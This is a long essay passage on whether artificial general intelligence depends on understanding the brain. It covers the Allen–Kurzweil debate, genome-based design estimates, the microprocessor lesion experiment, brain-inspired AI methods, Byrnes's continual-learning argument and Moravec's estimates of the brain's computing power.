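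They argued that brain science would take too long because its big discoveries, such as the columns of the cortex, come at irregular intervals. Copying the brain wouldn't avoid the problem, since a modeller would still have to know how the parts behave, just as simulating a bird's flight takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy. They also considered inventing intelligence from scratch, but saw no sign that AI research was speeding up. *Existential risk from AI* quotes the underlying premise, that nobody can write the software without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition".

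Allen and Greaves also expected the science to get harder because of what they called the complexity brake: the more people learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. A computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for its own job, so closer study keeps revealing more variety. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, suspected that the same brake slows research into cancer and the economy. One of his readers objected that science sometimes goes the other way, as when Newton simplified a hopelessly complicated world.

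A brake on understanding can cancel out exponential progress in instruments. Suppose that each step takes ten times as much work as the one before, a figure the neurologist Steven Novella used for illustration in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). Suppose also that instruments double in power every two and a half years, the recent pace for neural recordings. The time per step is then

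2.5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 8.3 years

and exponentially better tools produce only steady progress. If the work per step hardly rises, progress accelerates as Kurzweil expected. Nobody has measured which is the case, and AI Impacts makes this complaint about Allen's essay: without comparable measures of progress, "slow" doesn't tell anyone whether a field will reach a given point by 2045.

Novella gave speech recognition as an example of a field with diminishing returns. Its accuracy had almost stopped improving by 2010, partly because of the methods then in use. Researchers then switched to large trained networks, and in 2016 Microsoft reported a system that transcribed recorded telephone conversations about as accurately as professionals.

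### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read his book. The longer extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) include his defence of exponential trends, in which he compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, he wrote, but the gas as a whole obeys the laws of thermodynamics, and technology likewise follows a predictable course although single projects don't. The comparison is much less convincing for understanding, which has no agreed unit, than for the price of computing, which people can measure.

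His reply about the brain was more specific. If every circuit were unique, he argued, the brain's design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to write down. That figure is about right for a full list of connections. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits, so naming the target of each of 100 trillion synapses takes

10^14 × 37 / 8 ≈ 4.6 × 10^14 bytes

The genome is several hundred thousand times smaller, so the brain's design has to be repetitive. In 2011 Kurzweil still put the number of pattern recognisers in the cortex at about a billion.

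Kurzweil also denied wanting to simulate a brain without understanding it. He planned to learn how each type of neuron works and how the modules connect, and then use the resulting methods in AI. By contrast, Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand.

### How much design fits in a genome

Kurzweil had given the arithmetic in 2010, and it provoked a quarrel with PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, reproduces it:

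3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes

after compression: 50 million bytes

half of that for the brain: 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code

Edge's *One Half an Argument* put the compressed figure at 23 million bytes, while Kurzweil put it at 30 to 100 million in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*.

He called the compression lossless, but that claim is wrong. His example of redundancy was Alu, a sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times in the genome. The copies have accumulated different mutations, though, and a lossless program has to record every difference. The best programs for compressing DNA need about 1.6 bits per letter, which leaves about 600 million bytes.

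The total is still roughly right, though for a different reason. Most of the genome probably doesn't matter. Chris Rands and colleagues (2014) compared species and estimated that natural selection preserves 8.2 percent of human DNA, or 64 million bytes. In 2023 the Zoonomia project put the share at 10.7 percent, or 83 million bytes, at least. Assigning half the total to the brain was a guess, since most human genes are active in the brain but few are active only there.

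Myers disputed the step from genome to brain. Genes, he wrote, supply molecular tools, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would come to about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. RHEB helps control how cells multiply, but biologists had to discover this by altering one molecule and measuring the effects on others. Myers added that even predicting a protein's shape from its sequence was still an unsolved problem. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved it for single proteins in 2020, by training on known shapes, but biologists still can't work out everything a protein does in a cell from its shape alone.

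Kurzweil answered that he had used the genome only to estimate the brain's complexity and had never proposed to derive a brain from it. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, rejected even the estimate. He wrote that nobody can determine a limit on the complexity of what a process produces by measuring its starting point. In his analogy, we cannot learn the size of Microsoft Word by counting the transistors in an Intel processor, and a perfect emulator of the processor would not include the games that run on it.

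Myers was wrong about processes that take in nothing from outside. A short program that prints a trillion digits of pi describes them completely, however disorderly they look. But brain development takes in a great deal from outside. Novella pointed out that the visual cortex needs sight to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to language, so there is never a finished brain "prior to its interaction with the environment". Chance also affects which cells connect, and the genome does nothing without a cell whose chemistry can read it.

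These objections show that the genome doesn't limit the complexity of an adult brain, but they don't refute most of the argument about the initial design. Chance matters little to the design, since identical twins have different wiring and both can think. Experience matters a lot, but a machine can get experience too, as Kurzweil noted in 2011. The engineer must also supply a substitute for the cell's chemistry, and nobody knows how much of that chemistry a program would have to reproduce. With that reservation, a few tens of millions of bytes is a reasonable estimate of the size of the instructions evolution had to produce.

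There are 2^200,000,000 different files of 25 million bytes, and knowing the genome's size doesn't help an engineer find the right one. In terms of the condition C ≥ R(K), Kurzweil's argument suggests that the knowledge K a designer needs could be fairly compact, but it gives no estimate of how long the research would take.

Machine learning has since provided an example of a small design producing a large result. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each, and trains a language model with 124 million adjustable numbers, equal to the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. The files are short because they call on huge software libraries, much as a genome relies on the cell, and nearly all the information in the model comes from about eight million web pages. This fits Kurzweil's picture of intelligence better than Allen's, although researchers needed decades to arrive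 at those 600 lines.

### Neuroscience on a games chip

Kurzweil had promised that probes inside a computer's circuits would reveal what sensors outside the case could not. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on a processor that engineers already understood, the 1970s MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. A group of enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the switches that carry out its computations. A simulation built from these connections could run the original games and generated 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, without any measurement error.

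Jonas and Kording started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treated each game as a behaviour, and counted a spike each time a transistor switched on. They knew what a good explanation would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, then moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic.

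For the lesion study, they jammed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Another 186 each stopped only one game. These belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, which only that game needed during start-up, so a neuroscientist who called some of them the Donkey Kong transistors would be mistaken.

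Tuning curves were also misleading. Neuroscientists often use these curves to show how a cell's firing varies with something in the outside world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses, but none of the five they displayed directly helps set the brightness. The tuning probably arose because different stages of a game use different circuits and different colours.

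Their connectivity analyses did somewhat better. An algorithm that sorted part of the wiring diagram picked out transistors that store information, others that invert signals, and a group that controls the registers. These groups are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not show how it carries out an instruction. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the decoder influences the chip's status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, where results collect. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it reported an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

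Averaged over regions, the chip's activity had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products with no function. This weakens the case that the largest brain simulations resembled a brain, since there was little evidence for it other than their rhythms.

Jonas and Kording failed to get an explanation of the chip from the data, but the enthusiasts did duplicate it from its wiring and knowledge of what a transistor does. Their success suggests almost the opposite of what Communications of the ACM concluded from the experiment, which was that "we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics".

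### Replies to the chip experiment

The obvious objection to testing these methods on a microprocessor is that brains are noisy, work in parallel, and often tolerate damage that would stop a chip. The science writer Ed Yong answered that these differences should make the chip easier to understand. That is true of the chip's size and its single type of part, but less clear for lesions, because a method that suits a system that degrades gradually can fail on one that stops completely. Jonas and Kording accepted that their results might not carry over to brains, but saw little reason to expect the methods to work better there.

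Other critics blamed how the methods were used. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes a small network that played an arcade game, in which researchers damaged parts singly and in combination. Single lesions gave biased results because the parts work together, and lesions at several sites revealed contributions that single lesions had missed. However, the number of possible experiments grows quickly with the number of sites damaged at once. The 6502 processor has 3,510 possible single lesions, 6.2 million pairs and 7.2 billion triples.

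Jonas and Kording also never ran a program designed to isolate one operation, such as repeating the same sum, though they agreed that doing so would have made the lesions more informative. Good experiments on people do try this. Duncan's matched puzzles, for example, were meant to differ mainly in how heavily they load on g.

The third thing missing was a theory. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already imagined researchers who collect many findings about a computer but never learn how it works. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly attributes the failure to the lack of a prior theory about which structures do which computations. Jonas and Kording agreed that they could have searched for adders if they had known to look for them.

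More brain data helped researchers understand how flies keep track of their heading, but theorists had already described what the circuit does. In the 1990s they proposed that animals use a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity moves round as the animal turns. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a bump in the brain of a walking fly, and connectomes later showed much of the wiring that moves it. Nobody has a comparably exact description of what to look for in the case of planning or language.

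### Models that predict neurons

Since 2025 neuroscientists have had much better tools for predicting brain activity without such a theory. Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films and trained a large network to predict the responses. With a little extra data, the model worked for new mice. It also predicted responses to kinds of images it wasn't trained on, such as moving dots and noise. Google and Harvard researchers used their zebrafish recordings for a similar task, in which models forecast the next half-minute of activity.

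Meta's 2026 model TRIBE v2 predicts people's fMRI responses as they watch, listen or read. Its developers trained it on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, then ran classic experiments on it instead of on volunteers. The model reproduced many of the known results.

These models can be accurate without explaining the brain. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats reverse engineering as summarizing a circuit both faithfully and briefly, so storing a simulation of the whole circuit does not count. By that standard, a network with millions of adjustable numbers does not explain the brain, because the network is opaque too.

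The model is far easier to study than a living brain, though, because researchers can show it millions of images without tiring or losing an animal. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues (2025) used the model of mouse visual cortex to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds, then compared both with the MICrONS wiring map. Neurons that respond to similar features were more likely to connect, but similarity in where they respond did not explain the fine detail of the wiring. The model therefore helped researchers find a short, general rule of the kind Kurzweil hoped for. But the rule describes how neurons in visual cortex connect, which is still a long way from a method for reasoning.

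A good enough predictor of a whole brain might be sufficient for AGI without explaining how the brain works, but brain recordings are a poor source of training data. A thousand hours of fMRI, at one image every second or two, comes to two to four million images, each averaging over huge numbers of cells. Text is also a record of what human brains produce, and developers can collect trillions of words of it cheaply. TRIBE v2 relies on networks that had already learned from video, sound and text, so its success depends heavily on AI that developers built without brain scans. For now, predictive models help neuroscience more than they help developers build AGI.

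### The premise both sides shared

Allen and Kurzweil disagreed about how much people had to learn about the brain and how fast they could learn it, but both expected AGI to depend on that knowledge. Kurzweil, who held a weaker version of this view, wanted to use biologically inspired methods to speed up AI but conceded that much of the field had advanced "without significant insight" into how brains do similar things. Allen allowed for invention from scratch but thought the complexity brake would slow that too. A forum reader in *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* objected at the time that Allen concentrated too much on replicating human intelligence.

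The reader had a point, because trained networks now write, program and solve unfamiliar puzzles, although their developers had no deep science of cognition to work from and did not copy the brain's circuits. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Developers do not fully understand the networks either, although they can read every connection and record every unit, as Jonas and Kording could with their chip. Allen assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, but developers have built systems with a wide range of abilities without that understanding.

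The complexity brake may therefore slow neuroscience without delaying AGI much. By the same reasoning, faster brain mapping is weak evidence that AGI is near. Knowledge of the brain could matter more for abilities that training has not yet given AI systems, such as keeping new memories from one session to the next. If engineers cannot find a method by trial and error, they can study the brain, the only working example, but the complexity brake would then affect how long that takes.

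## Brain findings that reached working AI systems

Demis Hassabis hoped to take methods from the brain without waiting for neuroscientists to explain it in full. He earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience because he felt it "would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint" for AGI. The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) reports the plan he described that August, shortly before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses, including how people get from seeing things to abstract ideas, such as what a city is. Machine learning had no good method for that step. He and his colleagues at University College London would look for the brain's method with techniques ranging from imaging to single-cell recording, then rewrite it in whatever form worked best on computers. He rejected the Blue Brain Project's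 approach of copying neurons and synapses, which he said was at least 50 years from producing AGI.

Hassabis was still making the case for neuroscience seven years later, in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), written with Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues. The paper gave AI researchers two reasons to study the brain. It can suggest new algorithms, and it can validate existing ones. If an algorithm that engineers already use is also found in the brain, it probably belongs in a general intelligence and deserves more work.

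By 2023 he was less sure, and said on a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a centre for research on intelligence at MIT, that the best AI systems were "increasingly diverging" from how the brain works. He had realised this four or five years earlier, when larger language models kept improving predictably. Before that he would have expected machines to need a body or a simulated world to form abstract concepts, but training on the internet had turned out to be enough. He compared the internet to coal and oil, without which the Industrial Revolution would have had to begin with nuclear or solar power. He thought neuroscience might still help with planning and memory, but that its influence had perhaps peaked. In July 2025 he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030, three decades before the earliest date he had allowed for emulation.

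### From a cat's visual cortex to image recognition

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described single neurons in the visual cortex of cats that responded to lines at particular angles. They later distinguished simple cells, which respond to a line in one place, from complex cells, which respond to it anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in his 1980 neocognitron, which alternated layers of feature detectors with layers that tolerated small shifts in position, and applied the same detectors all over the image. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with a similar layout, a convolutional network, to read handwritten postcodes. They used backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce it. The method came from calculus, and nobody has shown that the brain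 uses it.

In 2010 Hassabis considered HMAX, a model from Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT, the state of the art in machine vision. HMAX followed the cortex more closely than LeCun's networks did, and its designers did not train it end to end. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest. Given five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two graphics chips.

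Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, told the CBMM panel that two ideas the network relied on came from thinking about neurons. One was a simpler formula for how strongly a unit responds to its input, which he adopted after two colleagues told him that the usual S-shaped curve was a poor model of a neuron. The other was dropout, which silences units at random during training, much as real neurons sometimes fail to fire.

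Research on the brain's visual system influenced AI, though it took half a century to produce a dominant method and contributed a general layout, not a detailed circuit. AI later informed the study of the brain as well. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues (2014) found that a network trained only to recognise objects could predict about half of the explainable variation in the responses of neurons high in the monkey visual system.

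Even the layout turned out to be unnecessary for recognizing images. In 2020 Google researchers cut images into patches and processed them much as a language model processes words, with very little of the convolutional design built in. Their network did slightly worse than good convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The design that engineers had borrowed from research on cat vision had reduced the amount of data a network needed.

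### Reward errors and dopamine

The best-known match between AI and the brain began in psychology. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to their surprise, the gap between the reward they expected and the one they got. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to predictions that change from moment to moment, and in 1988 Sutton published the general method, temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow each situation. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, it computes an error and corrects its estimate:

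δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and α sets how fast the learner changes its estimates. Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and let the expected reward before the light stay at 0, since nothing predicts the light.

| Trial | V(light) beforehand | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice is due |
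|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same, but no juice comes | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With training, the prediction error, δ, moves from the juice to the light that signals it. Wolfram Schultz had seen the same pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. At first they fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training they fired at the light, and if the juice failed to come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997) pointed out that this firing matched δ.

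By that time the method was nine years old, and Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already used it to train a program that played backgammon nearly as well as the best people. Psychology had influenced AI, which then gave neuroscientists an explanation for recordings they already had. The dopamine finding therefore counts as validation in the sense of the 2017 review. Validation can help engineers decide which methods to keep working on, but they had invented this one without the finding.

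Researchers have since reported more parallels between AI methods and dopamine neurons. In 2017 DeepMind researchers improved a game-playing program by having it predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Three years later Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice vary in how optimistic their predictions are, as the new method would suggest. Paul Masset and colleagues (2025) found that these neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022), however, disputed the basic theory, arguing that dopamine release in their mice better fitted a rule for working back from a reward to its likely cause.

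### Memory replay and the transformer

In 2013 DeepMind trained a network to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. A fuller version in 2015 reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. The program stored its last million frames of play and kept learning from random samples of them, so that it did not train on long runs of nearly identical pictures. This replay raised its average score in *Breakout* from about 10 to about 317.

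DeepMind described replay as biologically inspired in the 2015 paper, and Hassabis told the CBMM panel it was one of the smaller ideas that neuroscience had suggested. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories, does something similar. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton (1994) found that cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again as it slept. But Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student working on robot learning, had already published experience replay in 1992. The biology may have encouraged DeepMind to use the technique, but engineers had found it independently.

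Neuroscience contributed even less to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Attention Is All You Need*, by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google (2017), introduced it. For each word, the network computes how relevant every other word is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Researchers had developed this attention mechanism for machine translation and borrowed only its name from psychology. The Google team wanted a network that could process all the words of a sentence at once, because that suits graphics chips. Neuroscientists have since found uses for the design. James Whittington and colleagues (2022) showed that a transformer with a suitable way of encoding position is closely related to existing models of the hippocampus.

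The ideas that did come from brains or animals were found without scanners. Hubel and Wiesel used single electrodes, and Rescorla and Wagner worked from animal behaviour. Brain imaging, which was half of Hassabis's plan in 2010, has produced no comparable success.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton drew a broader conclusion from the history of AI in a short essay of March 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but in chess, Go, speech and vision, methods that used search or learning with increasing computing power eventually worked better. He argued that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that let a machine discover them itself. In terms of the condition C ≥ R(K), computing power can replace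 most kinds of knowledge, but not knowledge of how to learn.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within days in *A Better Lesson*. He objected that convolutional networks worked because people had built in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. People had also labelled the training pictures and designed each network, so he argued that human ingenuity had only moved to another part of the job. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, added that learning without a built-in model succeeds only where data are plentiful. Self-driving cars, for example, have little data on the rare situations they must handle.

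Later work weakened Brooks's first objection, since image networks can do without the convolutional layout if they are trained on enough pictures. His point about human labour has held up better, because a language model depends on trillions of words that people wrote. Sutton himself criticised this dependence in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and that systems which do learn that way would probably overtake them. The bitter lesson is an argument against copying the brain's finished knowledge or its specialised parts. It doesn't rule out borrowing a general way of learning, and Sutton's own best-known method drew a good deal from experiments on animals.

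### When a language model predicts a brain

Networks whose design borrows little from the brain might still end up working like one. To test this, researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to sentences, then feed the same sentences to a language model and save the activity of its units. Using most of the sentences, they fit a weighted sum of the units' activity to the response of each measured patch of brain. They then check how well this formula predicts responses to the remaining sentences, and divide the result by a ceiling, the best score any model could get given the noise in the recordings.

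Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2021) tested 43 models this way in *The neural architecture of language*. The best ones, all transformers, predicted nearly 100 percent of the explainable variance in some recordings, but much less in a set from people listening to long stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word generally predicted brain activity better too, which the researchers took as a sign that the human language system may be built for prediction. Some networks predicted brain activity fairly well even before training.

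Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found a simpler explanation for much of the language models' apparent success at predicting brain responses. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before holding some back for testing, so neighbouring sentences from one passage often fell on both sides of the split. Brain signals drift slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar responses whatever they mean. A trivial model that recorded only which sentences were close together in time outperformed the language models. When the researchers held back whole stretches of text instead, a sentence's length and position in the passage accounted for everything the untrained networks predicted in the main data set. Those two features and the meanings of individual words explained most of the trained model's success.

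Some results are more robust. Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) fitted a GPT-2-based model to the brain responses of five people reading 1,000 sentences. They used it to pick new sentences that should strongly activate the language areas or leave them quiet, and the choices worked in people whose data hadn't been used to fit the model. A model that relied on the order of the sentences would be unlikely to achieve this.

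Even a real match would not show that brains and models work alike. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that features useful for predicting words also transfer well to other language tasks, such as translation. Brains and models may simply both have picked up features that are useful for many purposes. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed models through training and compared the match with what the models could do at each stage. The match rose along with the models' grasp of grammar and levelled off early, while their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. If that holds up, the resemblance is mostly to the brain's language areas, which are largely separate from the regions active during hard reasoning. This resemblance gives no reason to think that larger models are converging on the way people think.

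### Byrnes's case for a missing algorithm

Hinton told the CBMM panel that for 50 years he had expected AI to work better the more it resembled the brain, but that he no longer really believed this. Steven Byrnes thinks the most important thing to borrow from the brain is still undiscovered.

Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, bases his argument on a division of the brain into a cortex that learns from scratch and inborn circuits that set its drives. In his account, the cortex and its partner regions learn to predict the world, propose thoughts and actions, and judge them by the reward they expect. The inborn circuits supply the reward, and he thinks they include circuits for compassion and friendship as well as for pain and hunger. To show why those circuits matter, he gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess but would act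 at random forever if its reward were always zero. He acknowledges that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, and researchers who model the mind, such as Joshua Tenenbaum, would reject his claim about the cortex.

People with this one brain design invented language, farming and science with no earlier examples to copy. Byrnes argues that a language model gets nearly all its power from imitating text, so it depends on what people have already worked out and could not invent language if its training data contained none. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel showed in 2017 that small networks can invent simple codes, but the networks did so because they were rewarded for cooperating, which is closer to Byrnes's picture than to imitation.

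Byrnes's sharpest argument concerns continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a model on data with all trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it a textbook on the subject. A student would need weeks to learn the material, and her brain would change as she did. She couldn't understand eigenvectors until she had absorbed matrices. The model's connections stay fixed, so it has to interpret the whole book afresh for each word it produces, using a fixed number of layers. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to build many new concepts on top of one another. The model can write notes, but in his view these only add to the text it has to interpret.

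If he is right, AGI could need surprisingly little computation. Byrnes guesses that a machine with human abilities and human speed would run on something like one gaming graphics card, and that developers could train it with a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this would be 2 × 10^22, less than the usual estimates of what a human brain performs while growing up. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that the computation language models need for a given performance halves every six to eight months. At the middle figure, a threefold reduction each year, a thousandfold reduction takes a little over six years. Byrnes expects a single discovery to bring a reduction that large, and for a system that can do far more than GPT-4.

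This is close to McCarthy's 1976 position that only knowledge was missing. But it does little to help predict dates, because nobody can say how long an unknown idea will take to find. In the 2026 revision, Byrnes puts brain-like superintelligence 5 to 25 years away but says it could arrive earlier or later than that.

### How the argument stands after 2026

Readers of the essay on continual learning disputed the claim about layers. One pointed out that a model's written notes pass through all the layers again, so a model that writes a long chain of notes can carry out far more steps in sequence than it can in a single pass. Training by reward could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. Byrnes doubted that any explanation would be good enough. Another reader suspected that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out models that do eight hours of a programmer's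 work. Byrnes replied that such tasks involve no real learning for a system that has read two billion lines of code, which would take a person a hundred years of reading day and night. He may be right about the tasks, but he also concedes that a great deal of skilled work needs no new concepts.

Long games test how much a model can do with notes. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and a month later the newer model Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. Neither run depended on special training for the game. The internet is full of advice on *Pokémon*, though, so finishing these games is weak evidence that a model can master something unfamiliar. The same essay estimates that a frontier model uses roughly 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token (a word or part of one) and that a ten-year-old's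 brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. At 100 tokens a second, the model would use about a twenty-fifth as much computation as the child's brain.

AI's progress in mathematics is more of a problem for Byrnes. In 2025 he told the podcaster Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, that he didn't expect AI to be doing Nobel-level research in 2027. The following March, Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had just learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Byrnes had used it as an example of how brilliant people can fail to find an elegant answer for a very long time.

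That makes it hard to argue that systems built on language models cannot get much beyond existing human knowledge. It also counts against Byrnes's remark earlier in the year that mathematicians saw no useful new concepts coming from these models. A proof can be original without introducing concepts that others go on to use, but a problem that no one had solved in more than 160 years probably needed more than a rearrangement of familiar steps.

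Byrnes's best defence is that computers can check proofs, so developers can reward a model for correct ones and train it well past imitation. This is much harder to do in business or politics, where results take years and have many causes. His test for AGI is whether an AI can found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Progress has been uneven in research as well. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, found clear changes in the rate of discovery in mathematics and software vulnerabilities. It found no appreciable acceleration in public records of algorithmic optimisation, which include efforts to train small networks as fast as possible, even though language models had contributed to some of them. A faster way to train networks is a modest version of the discovery that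 Byrnes is waiting for. METR called the lack of acceleration a puzzle, since one group had reported in January that a simple model could cheaply advance all five optimisation problems it tried.

Success with language models does not refute Byrnes's other claim, that a far more efficient way of learning exists. A brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far fewer words than a language model does, so that method remains to be found, even if AGI arrives without it. The linear algebra experiment would be more informative about continual learning than another famous theorem. A developer could run it by filtering a modern data set, but nobody had done so when Byrnes proposed it.

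## Calculations of the brain's computing power

Byrnes guesses that an AGI with the right algorithm could run on one gaming graphics card. Knowing how much computation a human brain performs helps in judging guesses like this. That amount, B, is measured in FLOP/s and is known to be enough for general intelligence because human brains achieve it with that much. People have tried to calculate B since at least the 1950s, and their answers differ enormously, partly because they disagree about which events in a brain count as computation.

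### Moravec's three figures

Moravec's first estimate of the brain's computing power was about 10^12 operations per second. He got this figure by estimating how many switching operations a brain carries out each second and comparing them with switching in computer circuits. When he first wrote this up in 1974, computers in AI laboratories performed a million operations per second, and other researchers thought he was extremely pessimistic.

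Estimating the brain's computing power by counting switches is hard because nobody knows how much useful work each one does. In the 1980s Moravec instead looked for a part of the brain whose job programs could already do, and scaled up from the computing power those programs needed. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and robots need something similar.

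Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the calculation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer doing the retina's job would need

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

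The remaining step is to multiply by the size of the brain relative to the retina. Moravec first compared the numbers of neurons. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and took the brain to be 100,000 times as large:

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

| When | What he started from | How he scaled it up | Operations per second |
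|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching in neurons and circuits | Counted the whole brain | 10^12 |
| 1980s | The retina | By number of neurons | 10^13 |
| 1990s | The retina | By volume | 10^14 |

Moravec's scaling from the retina to the whole brain is shaky. In his 1998 paper, he put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion. That ratio of 1,000 would give 10^12, so he must have used other counts or allowed for cell size to reach his figure from the 1980s. His volumes are also doubtful. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about eleven square centimetres and is roughly a quarter of a millimetre thick. With those dimensions, the brain is only about 5,000 times as large as the retina, and the same method gives 5 × 10^12.

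Even the highest of the three figures allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that each do the job of about a thousand neurons at once. His figure therefore depends on programmers finding shortcuts for the rest of the brain as good as those they had found for the retina.

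### Checking the figure against chess

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate that the brain runs at the equivalent of 10^14 instructions per second. The special chips in Deep Blue did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Deep Blue and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, were close to equal in 1997. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Moravec found this plausible for probably the best player ever, but added in *Power and Presence* (1998) that hardly anyone else could apply their brain to chess so efficiently.

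But nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain performed 10^16 operations per second, the same argument would require an efficiency of one in 3,000, which is no less plausible for an organ that did not evolve to play chess.

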